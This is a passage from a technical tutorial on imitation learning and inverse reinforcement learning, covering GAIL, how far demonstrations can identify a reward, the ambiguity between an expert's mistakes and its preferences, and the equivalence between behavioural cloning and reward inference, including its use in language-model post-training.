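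When actions have uncertain results, the exact distribution over routes is usually too hard to compute, and the 2008 method approximates it. A 2010 version by Ziebart and co-authors uses *causal entropy*, H(π), which counts only the randomness in the driver's own choices. It is the expected sum of −ln π(a|s) over a drive. In a form close to that of Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the aim is to find the cost C that maximises

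min over π of [J_C(π) − β · H(π)] − J_C(π*).

The inner minimum finds the soft-optimal policy for C, and the whole expression is large when the expert has a low cost and other policies have a high one. The weight β, which is unrelated to DAgger's mixing probability, sets how strongly the objective favours randomness. If two actions lead to total costs that differ by 1, the soft-optimal policy takes the lower-cost action 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β = 0.1. Because the soft-optimal policy sometimes takes the worse action, an occasional poor choice by the expert doesn't rule out an otherwise plausible cost.

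### A classifier as the cost: GAIL

Ho and Ermon proved that if one runs this procedure with no restriction on the cost function and then optimises the cost it finds, the resulting policy takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. The cost penalises behaviour that is more common in the learner's drives than in the expert's. Someone who needs only a policy can therefore train it directly to match the expert's behaviour.

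With finite recordings, exact matching would forbid every combination of state and action that the expert happened not to record. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, instead trains a neural network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. This network is the *discriminator*, D(s, a), and it estimates the probability that a given pair of state and action came from the learner. The objective is

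min over π of max over D of E_π[ln D(s, a)] + E_π*[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − β · H(π),

where E_π and E_π* are averages over the learner's and the expert's pairs. Each round has three steps. The current policy drives and records what happens, the discriminator takes a training step to separate those recordings from the expert's, and the policy takes a reinforcement-learning step with ln D(s, a) as its cost. A limit on how far the policy can change in one step reduces the effect of noisy estimates.

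If the learner visits the ditch and the expert never does, an ideal discriminator gives D = 1 there and the cost is ln 1 = 0. On stretches where the two behave alike, D = 0.5 and the cost is about −0.69. The cost is therefore higher at every step the car spends in the ditch, even though the demonstrations never include it. If training succeeds completely, D is 0.5 everywhere and the cost is the same for all behaviour. GAIL then produces a good policy but no cost function that could be used on another road.

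Ho and Ermon designed GAIL to remove the dependence on hand-picked features. They note that feature-based methods generally fail to produce expert-like policies when the class of costs is too narrow to explain the expert's behaviour. A network can represent many more costs, but a flexible discriminator may learn to separate the expert's drives from the learner's by something no sensible cost would include, such as the time of day in the camera images.

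### Three ways to compare the learner with the expert

Swamy and colleagues put these methods in the same framework as cloning and DAgger. They call the average of a function f over states and actions a *moment*, and treat imitation as a game in which an opponent chooses f to expose the largest difference between learner and expert. Writing f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) when π picks the action, the three differences are:

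- Rewards: E[f(s, π)] with s from d_π, minus E[f(s, π*)] with s from d_π*.
- Values on the expert's states: E[f(s, π) − f(s, π*)] with s from d_π*.
- Values on the learner's states: E[f(s, π) − f(s, π*)] with s from d_π.

In the first, f is a possible cost of one step. The other two come from the two forms of the performance difference lemma, and in them f is a possible cost-to-go, which includes the cost of later steps. If the learner reduces the largest difference to ε, the imitation gap has the following bounds, up to constant factors.

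| What the learner matches | Access it needs | Bound on the gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Demonstrations and rollouts | εT | Maximum-entropy methods, GAIL |
| Values on the expert's states | Demonstrations only | εT² | Behavioural cloning |
| Values on the learner's states | Rollouts and an interactive expert | εuT | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

Because ε measures something different in each row, the bounds do not show that reward matching is T times better than cloning. A cost-to-go can be as large as T, so Swamy and colleagues scale it down by a multiple of T before measuring ε. In the earlier example, the learner goes wrong only at the first step of the 100-step road, with probability 0.1, and ends in the ditch. On the expert's states, ε = 0.001 and εT² = 10. In reward matching, f can penalise every step in the ditch, so ε, the average difference per step, is 0.10 and εT is also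 10.

The policy and its extra cost are the same in both calculations. To reduce the reward-matching ε to 0.001, the learner could go into the ditch on only one drive in 1,000, which is harder to achieve but guarantees more. The third row gives the same answer here, because u = 100 and ε = 0.001, so εuT = 10.

A learner can use rollouts to find out whether it recovers from its errors, which it cannot tell from the expert's states. It can also use them to choose actions that make its errors less costly. In an example adapted from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023), a road has three lanes, only the right-hand lane has a cost, of 1 per step, and the expert always stays in the middle. At step 2, the learner's faulty policy moves the car one lane to the right with probability 0.1, and the car goes straight from then on. Cloning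 copies the expert and stays in the middle at step 1, so over 100 steps the fault adds 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 to the expected cost. With rollouts, the learner can discover that moving left at step 1 makes the fault harmless and brings its expected cost down to the expert's.

Whether the learner finds this detour depends on the reward class. If the class also contained a reward for staying in the middle lane, moving left would count as a serious departure from the expert. A large class can therefore keep a learner from using a safe alternative that the true cost would allow.

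### A hard problem inside an easier one

Finding a good policy for each proposed reward takes most of the effort in the loop. Swamy and colleagues (2023) prove that the number of interactions the standard loop needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. They illustrate this with a tree in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. With two choices at each of 20 junctions, there are 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. A learner that matches rewards may have to search all of them, while a cloned learner makes 20 separate choices between two turns.

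Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, point out that inverse reinforcement learning puts a harder problem, reinforcement learning, inside the presumably easier problem of imitation. GAIL does not fully solve the inner problem in each round, but Ho and Ermon found that it still needed about as much interaction with the environment as training their expert by reinforcement learning on the true cost.

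The proposed reward also keeps changing. Suppose it gives 1 point for the expert's route, 2 points for one route the learner hasn't tried, and nothing for the rest. The learner searches until it finds the 2 points. The new reward must then rate the expert above what the learner just did, so the algorithm moves the 2 points to another untried route. The best policy can therefore change completely from one round to the next. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example and reports related instability in GAIL-style training, where new rewards repeatedly widened the measured gap even as the learner improved on the old ones. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training is very sensitive to its settings.

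### Starting from the expert's states

The demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, so the learner doesn't have to search everywhere. Swamy and colleagues' 2023 algorithms use this by starting practice drives from states in the recordings. At each of these states, the learner only has to find which action leads to a good result under its current policy. The number of interactions per round then grows with T³ and the square of the number of actions, instead of exponentially.

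But the learner again trains on the expert's states, and in the worst case its gap grows with T², as in cloning. Their combined method, FILTER, starts some practice drives from recorded states and others from the usual starting point. Starting half of them from recorded states worked best for simulated walking robots. In a maze, where finding the way is the main difficulty, starting all of them from recorded states worked better. FILTER also must be able to put the learner in any recorded state. Many simulators allow this, but *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as impractical for real robots.

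### Competing with the expert

Ren and colleagues reduce the search in another way, by not requiring the learner to find the best policy for each proposed reward. If the algorithm chooses the rewards well and the learner does about as well as the expert on average across them, the mixture of the learner's policies also does about as well as the expert under the true reward. In the example with the 2 points, the learner could ignore the points and stay on the expert's route.

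The HyPE algorithm trains on a mixture of the learner's and the expert's experience, so the learner sees good behaviour without having to discover it. HyPER also learns a model of the environment and practises inside that model, starting from states the expert visited. This gives it the benefit of resets without having to move a real robot into position. In a large simulated maze with a four-legged robot, FILTER and the other interactive baselines earned no reward. HyPER matched the performance of cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed with real resets. HyPER relies on learning an accurate model, which may be harder outside a simulator.

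Wu and Choudhury likewise add the expert's experience to the learner's memory, and they also use the expert's actions when estimating a state's value. On four simulated robots, their methods reached 70% of the expert's performance between 2.1 and 18 times faster than a maximum-entropy baseline. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, attribute GAIL's need for so much interaction to on-policy learning, which trains only on drives by the current policy. Their version also learns from earlier drives.

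### Removing the inner loop

Some methods update the policy and the reward together. In the scheme Chen and colleagues describe, each round improves the policy once and makes one small change to the reward, instead of solving a full reinforcement-learning problem. Their own algorithm, PIRO, also limits how much the reward can change at once. Its theory guarantees that the fit to the expert improves at every step if the policy for each reward is computed exactly, but PIRO can only approximate that policy.

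Another approach, used in IQ-Learn, is to learn only the long-run value of each action, then recover the reward by subtracting the expected value of the next state. This needs no separate reward model, but the learned values depend on how the environment responds to actions. Ren and colleagues warn that such methods may give inconsistent results if the demonstrations come from cars whose wheels grip the road differently.

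It might seem simpler to start adversarial training from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon suggested. Experiments have repeatedly found little benefit, because the policy tends to get worse early in training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace this to the reward, which still starts out random. Their bound on the gap after K rounds includes the term

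(1/K) · (gap under the true reward − gap under the initial reward),

where both gaps are those of the initial policy. If the cloned policy is 10 worse than the expert but the untrained reward rates them equally, this term is 10/K. More rounds reduce it, but a better starting reward would reduce it sooner.

Xu and colleagues obtain such a reward from the same cloning run. They assume that the expert is soft-optimal with β = 1. If V(s) is the expected future reward from state s, including the entropy bonus, and s′ is the next state, then

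ln π*(a|s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

Over a whole drive, the V terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy. The difference in total reward between any two policies is therefore the same whether the reward is ln π* or r. The learner can use the logarithm of its cloned policy as the initial reward, but it still needs rollouts to correct that reward in states the expert rarely visited, where the cloned probabilities are least reliable. Xu and colleagues prove that this approach can improve on the bound for ordinary adversarial imitation, and it outperformed existing adversarial methods in their experiments.

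## What demonstrations leave undetermined about the cost

A learner can use the logarithm of its cloned policy as a reward, although the expert was probably pursuing a different one. Both rewards fit the same recordings, as do infinitely many others. This ambiguity matters little for ranking policies on the road where the expert drove, but it matters more for driving on a different road or correcting the expert's mistakes, which require much more knowledge of the true reward.

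### Zero, rescaled and shaped rewards

A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because all behaviour is then optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe another trivial explanation, in which the expert's action in each state earns a positive reward and every other action earns zero.

Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to the reward at every step, also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore treats this kind of ambiguity as superficial.

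Other changes can make a reward look completely different. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *potential-based shaping*, which adds to each step's reward the term

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ can assign any number to each state. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. In effect, the car gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. Over a long drive everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. If the task has a fixed last step, Φ must also be zero at the end.

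Suppose a car is either on the road or on a verge to its right. Steering left puts it on the road at the next step and steering right puts it on the verge, wherever it was before. The true reward is −1 for each step on the verge and 0 for each step on the road. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 on the verge and 0 on the road gives these shaped rewards:

| State | Steering | Next state | True reward | Shaped reward |
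|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Left | Road | 0 | 0 |
| Road | Right | Verge | 0 | 9 |
| Verge | Left | Road | −1 | −11 |
| Verge | Right | Verge | −1 | −2 |

The same behaviour is optimal under both rewards, although the shaped reward seems to describe a driver who enjoys leaving the road and hates coming back. Leaving the road and returning at the next step earns 9 + 0.9 × (−11) = −0.9 under the shaped reward and 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 under the true reward. Staying on the road earns 0 under both. From the verge, every plan earns 10 less under the shaped reward, so returning at once is still best.

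Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowledge of the dynamics, shaping and rescaling are the only changes to the reward certain to keep the optimal policy. Within a single known task, many more changes keep it, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all of them. In the example, a driver who already steers left would still do so if the true reward for steering right were lowered from 0 to −100.

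### What a soft-optimal expert reveals

An expert who always takes the best action shows only which action is best. If the expert chooses partly at random, the frequencies also show how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues worked out what this leaves open when the expert is soft-optimal and the learner knows the expert's exact policy, the dynamics, γ and β. For any function v that gives each state a number, exactly one reward fits the expert's behaviour and makes v(s) the expert's expected future reward, including the entropy bonus:

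r(s, a) = β · ln π*(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)].

The last two terms are shaping with potential −v. The expert's behaviour determines the logarithm but not v, because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to, and the driver's choice reflects only the sum of the two. Counting confirms this, since the reward for two states with two actions each has four numbers, but the policy has only one independent probability per state, so two of the reward numbers remain free.

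In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a soft-optimal expert's behaviour determines how all policies rank in the environment where the expert acted. If the expert is exactly optimal, its behaviour determines which policies are best but, outside a few special cases, not how the others rank. A learner that imitates an exactly optimal expert but can't represent the best policy might therefore choose the worse of two imperfect ones.

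These results assume finite lists of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as positions and steering angles. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, it also bounds the squared error in the weights by a quantity proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This error measure ignores changes to the weights that don't affect behaviour, so the ambiguity remains.

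### Watching the expert elsewhere

Demonstrations from a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can rule out many candidate rewards. Suppose a less patient driver has γ = 0.5. Under the true reward in the table, this driver stays on the road. Under the shaped reward, the driver would do better to swerve onto the verge and stay there, gaining 9 at once and losing 2 at each later step, for a discounted total of 7. Seeing this driver stay on the road therefore rules out the shaped reward.

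Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two soft-optimal experts typically determine their shared reward up to an added constant if the experts differ in discount factor or dynamics. The experts' actions must have varied enough effects, or some shaped reward may still fit both experts. If their discount factors and dynamics are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can also cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers three experts as well as two, and experts who share an environment but discount differently.

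Sometimes the learner can choose the environments in which it watches the expert. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that identifies a reward over d states to within ε after watching the expert in on the order of log(d/ε) environments. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is about 12. The algorithm assumes that the learner can put the expert in any environment, which would be hard to arrange with a real driver. The paper also gives a simpler method for learners with a limited choice of environments.

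A fixed end to the task can also help identify the reward. At the last step of the 100-step road, the driver has no further steps to plan for, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known reward for finishing. Comparing this choice with earlier ones helps separate the immediate reward from the value of future states. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward function is the same at every step and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

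Without such evidence, researchers have to choose among the candidate reward functions by assumption. Economists often set the reward of one option, such as doing nothing, to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this approach. The designer specifies the average reward in each state under a reference policy, and the method computes the one reward function that matches both that average and the expert's behaviour.

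In a simulation with 20 actions, the researchers estimated this average from separate records of outcomes. With 5,000 trajectories of these records, the recovered reward had a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 when they instead assumed, correctly, that one action had a reward of zero. However, outcome records partially measure the reward, and imitation learners usually don't have such records.

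### When ranking policies is enough

Any reward of the form Cao and colleagues describe can be used to compare policies on the same road. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, when the dynamics and discount factor are fixed, all these rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies. The cloned reward, ln π*, is the case where β = 1 and v is zero everywhere.

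In the two-state example, a soft-optimal expert with β = 1 steers left 71% of the time in either state. The cloned reward is therefore ln 0.71 = −0.34 for steering left and ln 0.29 = −1.24 for steering right. Starting on the road, always steering left earns a discounted total of 0 under the true reward, and always steering right earns −9. Under the cloned reward the totals are −3.4 and −12.4, which also differ by 9. Optimising the cloned reward would produce a policy that always steers left, which improves on the expert, who steers onto the verge 29% of the time.

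The theorem requires the following:

- The expert is soft-optimal.
- The expert takes every action with some probability, and these probabilities don't come arbitrarily close to zero.
- The recorded states cover those that the expert's actions can lead to.
- The learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

The learner doesn't need to know β, because a wrong value rescales the differences without changing the ranking.

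A deterministic expert violates the second condition. It takes all other actions with probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the cloned reward is the same for a slight drift as for a plunge into the ditch. Estimation is already difficult when probabilities are small but above zero. In the paper's error bound for recovered rewards, the error from estimating the policy grows with 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on the probability of any action. If a driver steers towards the ditch once in 10,000 times, this factor is at least 100. The estimated reward is therefore least reliable for rare actions, which on the road include the most serious mistakes.

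### Taking the reward to another road

The main reason to recover a reward is to use it in conditions the expert never faced. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics. People adapt their decisions when the rules change, so patterns in their past behaviour may not predict how they will respond. Predicting their response requires knowing what they are trying to achieve.

Suppose the verge in the two-state example moves to the left, so that steering left leads onto it. The true reward still penalises being on the verge, and its best policy now steers right. The cloned reward penalises steering right wherever that leads, so its best policy drives onto the verge and stays there. A cloned policy would make the same mistake most of the time.

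The shaped reward can fail when the discount factor alone changes. At γ = 0.9 it gives the same best policy as the true reward, but at γ = 0.5 its best policy leaves the road permanently. If the potential on the verge is 1,000 instead of 10, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.899 is enough to make leaving the road worthwhile.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, the maximum. If the dynamics change at all, some pairs of rewards that both fit the expert's original behaviour are a distance of 1 apart under the new dynamics. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions have no effect.

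This doesn't contradict the theorem by Ng and colleagues that shaping is harmless under any dynamics, because the theorem assumes that the shaping term depends on the state the car actually reaches. A learner that has watched only one road can't tell how much of the reward is for steering right and how much is for ending up on the verge, because on that road the two always go together.

The result by Skalse and Abate describes the worst case over all possible rewards, and restricting the reward class may exclude the bad candidates. In the two-state example, if the reward may depend only on where the car is, the shaped and cloned rewards are excluded and only the true reward remains, up to a constant. The robot that plans city routes from a preference for few stop signs relies on the same kind of restriction. But the designer has to choose the restriction, since demonstrations on one road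 fit the excluded rewards just as well.

### Mistakes or preferences

The soft-optimal model treats an expert's mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the learner then has to infer both the reward and the *planner* from the same behaviour. The planner is their term for the process, good or bad, by which a person turns a reward into actions.

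Any reward fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. A driver who always stays on the road may want to be there and plan well, may want to be on the verge but always choose the worst action for getting there, or may want nothing and drive out of habit. More data can't settle which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even when the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

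Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both planner and reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour is enough to reproduce the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero;
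- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation of the same behaviour, of about the same length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their negation.

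Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The results on simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

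Paul Christiano makes a related argument in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. A learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations could imitate that person perfectly. To do better, it would have to know which parts of the person's behaviour were mistakes. Predicting the behaviour more accurately doesn't help, because a perfect prediction includes the mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair".

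Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another, where people behave roughly rationally. These models probably won't work for designing a city or running a company.

### Wrong models of the expert

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms avoid the problem by assuming that the expert plans in a particular way, such as soft-optimally. Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong this assumption can be before the inferred reward misleads. An algorithm that assumes a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error in that assumption. If an algorithm assumes a soft-optimal expert, the reward it infers still ranks all policies correctly when β is wrong, but not when the assumption is wrong in any other way.

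The *Boltzmann-rational* model assumes that an action's probability rises exponentially with its long-run value, calculated as if the expert acted optimally afterwards. The model is less sensitive to errors in this assumption when the learner needs only the best policy. It then works for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

Under each of these models, even a slight error in the discount factor γ or the dynamics can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one on the scale from 0 to 1, about as far apart as two unrelated rewards. Researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and people may not discount by a constant factor. Behavioural studies suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, so they may prefer a larger, later reward when both options are distant but switch to the smaller one when it is close. *Partial Identifiability in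 Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier studies of identifiability all assumed a constant factor.

Small errors in estimating the expert's policy can also reverse the inferred preference. If an expert steers left 50.1% of the time, a sampling error could put the estimate at 49.9%. Skalse and Abate prove that arbitrarily small errors can cause such reversals, but their proof relies on experts who are almost indifferent between all policies, and they expect such experts to be rare.

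Behaviour in one environment can't show that the soft-optimal model is wrong, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, by Cao and colleagues' formula. Watching the expert in two environments partly tests the model, because a single reward might not fit both.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to make the model more accurate, either by adding known human biases by hand or by learning the model from data. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. Improving the model can therefore help, even though the theory offers no guarantee for a nearly correct one.

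### Aiming for less than the true reward

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They propose building a small set of these *normative assumptions* into the learner, since it can't infer them from behaviour alone.

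Many uses of an inferred reward don't require recovering the true one. Skalse and Abate note that for imitation, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the expert's real aims as long as it helps the learner imitate. Feature matching relies on this, since it works without identifying which reward in its class is true.

When an application needs the expert's preferences, Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and using optimisation methods that allow for errors in the reward.

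A reader of Christiano's post suggested that when a person's preference is unclear, the system could aim instead to protect the person's ability to act and choose, even if this satisfies fewer of their preferences. The system would then need to know much less about what the person values, but it would still have to recognise which cases are unclear.

### Copied mistakes and pursued mistakes

Suppose the expert brakes too late, and therefore too hard, at every junction. A cloned policy learns to do the same. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumes the expert's mistakes are random may infer a reward for hard braking, because the habit is too regular to be noise. A car that optimises this reward may also brake hard on open stretches, where the expert never did.

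The inferred reward can also be wrong about places the expert never went. Suppose a locked gate keeps every driver out of a field beside the road. The demonstrations fit both a reward that is high in the field and one that is low there. If someone opens the gate, a learner that optimises the first reward will drive into the field. A cloned policy might also end up there if small errors accumulate, but it does not optimise a reward that would draw it in.

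Optimisation increases this risk because it favours the states with the highest inferred reward, which may be high only because the estimate is wrong. Cloning avoids this risk, but it gives the learner no reason to brake earlier than the expert did. A learner that optimised the right reward could correct the late braking.

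## When cloning and inverse reinforcement learning give the same answer

Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning lead to different mistakes with the late-braking expert, but in many other cases they lead to the same policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that fitting a reward under the soft-optimal model gives the same policy as maximum likelihood, the method behind log-loss cloning. The result requires that both methods choose from the same set of policies, and that either the data is unlimited or the environment has no chance events.

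### One step, two actions

Suppose a task has a single step, and the expert steers left in 80% of the recordings and right in 20%. Cloning with the log loss looks for the probability p of steering left that minimises

−0.8 · ln p − 0.2 · ln(1 − p),

and the answer is p = 0.8.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for two rewards, r_L and r_R. With β = 1, the soft-optimal policy steers left with probability exp(r_L) / (exp(r_L) + exp(r_R)), and the most that any policy can earn, counting the entropy bonus, is ln(exp(r_L) + exp(r_R)). The learner minimises the difference between this maximum and the expert's average reward:

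ln(exp(r_L) + exp(r_R)) − 0.8 · r_L − 0.2 · r_R.

The rewards r_L = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and r_R = ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 do this. Their exponentials are 0.8 and 0.2, so the soft-optimal policy reproduces the expert's frequencies. The exponentials also sum to 1, which makes the first term zero and leaves exactly the cloning loss.

Adding 1.61 to both rewards gives 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are 4 and 1, so the policy still steers left 80% of the time. The loss doesn't change either, because the maximum and the expert's average both rise by 1.61. The recordings therefore determine only the difference between the two rewards, which is 1.39 for β = 1 and 2.77 for β = 2.

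### The return decomposition

In a longer task, an action also matters for where it leads. The formula that turned a cloned policy into a starting reward accounts for this through V, the expected future reward including the entropy bonus. For any β, it is

β · ln p(a|s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

To get from single steps to a whole drive, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add and subtract the value of the state that the car actually reached, then sum over the steps. Most of the V terms cancel, which leaves

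−β · Σ ln p(a_t|s_t) = [V₀ − Σ r(s_t, a_t)] + Σ δ_t.

The left side is β times the cloning loss for this drive. On the right, V₀ is the average of V over the possible starting states, which is the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve. The bracket is therefore that maximum minus this drive's total reward, which is the loss in inverse reinforcement learning.

The last sum is a correction for luck. Each term is

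δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})],

the value of the state the car reached minus the average value of the states its last action could have led to. If the car hits a patch of ice, δ is negative. The sum also includes a term for the starting state, which may be better or worse than average.

Luck averages out to zero no matter who chooses the actions, so with unlimited recordings, β times the cloning loss equals the inverse reinforcement learning loss for every reward in the class. The same rewards therefore minimise both losses. This is true even if the expert isn't soft-optimal, though the learner can then only approximate the expert.

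With limited recordings, the two losses still agree if every drive starts in the same state and each action always has the same result, because every δ is then zero. If only the starting state varies, the learner can make the losses agree by averaging V₀ over the recorded starting states.

In this theorem, "cloning" means picking the most likely policy from the soft-optimal policies of a given reward class, rather than from all the policies a neural network could represent.

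Part of the equivalence predates the decomposition. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that maximum-entropy feature matching also maximises the likelihood of the data. The decomposition adds the exact conditions under which this fails in a finite sample.

### A lucky drive

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example in which the correction matters. In driving terms, the car starts on the verge. Steering left always brings it back onto the road, while going straight does so half the time. At the second step, the driver either accelerates or brakes. Only accelerating earns a reward, which may differ between the verge and the road. In the single recorded drive, the driver goes straight, happens to end up on the road, and accelerates.

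The table gives both losses for three candidate rewards, with β = 1.

| Reward for accelerating on the verge | Reward for accelerating on the road | Cloning loss | Luck (δ) | Inverse reinforcement learning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.292 | 0.946 | 0.346 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.643 | 1.368 | 0.275 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.480 | 1.054 | 0.426 |

The first candidate has the lowest cloning loss, but the second has the lowest inverse reinforcement learning loss. A higher reward on the verge makes the driver more likely to risk going straight, which reduces the cloning loss. But it increases the inverse reinforcement learning loss, because the best policy could earn more while this drive's earnings stay the same. Over many drives, about half of the cars that went straight would stay on the verge, so the two methods' results would differ less.

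The example also shows that the cloning loss can be harder to minimise. The middle candidate lies halfway between the other two, yet its cloning loss is higher than either of theirs. The cloning loss is therefore not convex in the reward, and an optimiser that always moves downhill may not reach the lowest point. The inverse reinforcement learning loss is convex for any set of recordings, because it is the maximum over policies of functions that are linear in the reward, and a maximum of linear functions is always convex.

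*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) describes the likelihood problem as well-behaved in this sense when the reward is a weighted sum of features. This holds for an average over unlimited data, where luck cancels out, but it can fail in a finite sample, as the lucky drive shows.

### Every policy is soft-optimal for some reward

The equivalence also works in the other direction. Take any policy p that gives every action some probability, and set the reward for each action to β · ln p(a|s). At the last step of the task, the value of any state is

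V(s) = β · ln Σ_a exp(ln p(a|s)) = β · ln 1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1. At the step before, the driver has nothing to gain from reaching one state instead of another, so the choice again depends only on the immediate reward, as in the one-step task. Repeating this argument back to the start shows that V is zero everywhere and that p is soft-optimal.

If V is zero everywhere, every δ is also zero, even when actions have random results. Cloning over a policy class is therefore the same as inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards β · ln p for that class, with any number of recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call these rewards *myopic* because the best action never depends on what comes later. Converting a cloned policy into such a reward adds no knowledge of what the expert was trying to achieve, and the reward can fail on another road.

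A learner can still use the converse to split the problem into two steps. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that first clones the policy by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on complicated policies, and then uses least squares to select a suitable reward for it. The reward therefore depends on the designer's assumptions as well as on the cloned policy.

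### Deterministic transitions in text

The finite-data result applies to language models because writing text involves no chance events outside the model. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the next state is the text so far with the chosen word or word fragment added. The transitions are therefore deterministic and known. Prompts vary, but this affects only the starting state.

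Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a similar equivalence for training on preferences, where people choose the better of two answers. One approach trains a reward model on these choices and then optimises the language model against it. The other adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answers more likely. With exact optimisation and an entropy bonus, the two approaches have the same solution if the reward class consists of the log-probabilities that policies in the policy class assign to whole answers. Swamy and colleagues note that passing the data through a reward model can lose information but not add any, and that sampling the language model's own answers doesn't add any either.

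They also examined SPIN, a self-play method that treats demonstrations as the preferred answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In a simplified version, its average update is the same as that of ordinary supervised training on the demonstrations. The model's own answers add a term proportional to the slope of the total probability of all answers, which is zero because that total is always 1. This holds for any policy or reward class.

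Other methods add an explicit penalty to cloning. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) rewrite inverse soft-Q-learning, the approach used in IQ-Learn, as maximum likelihood plus a penalty on *temporal differences*, which compare the value of an action with the value of the state it leads to. The penalty links the choices within an answer, whereas ordinary cloning scores each next word separately.

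### What the reward class and the dynamics add

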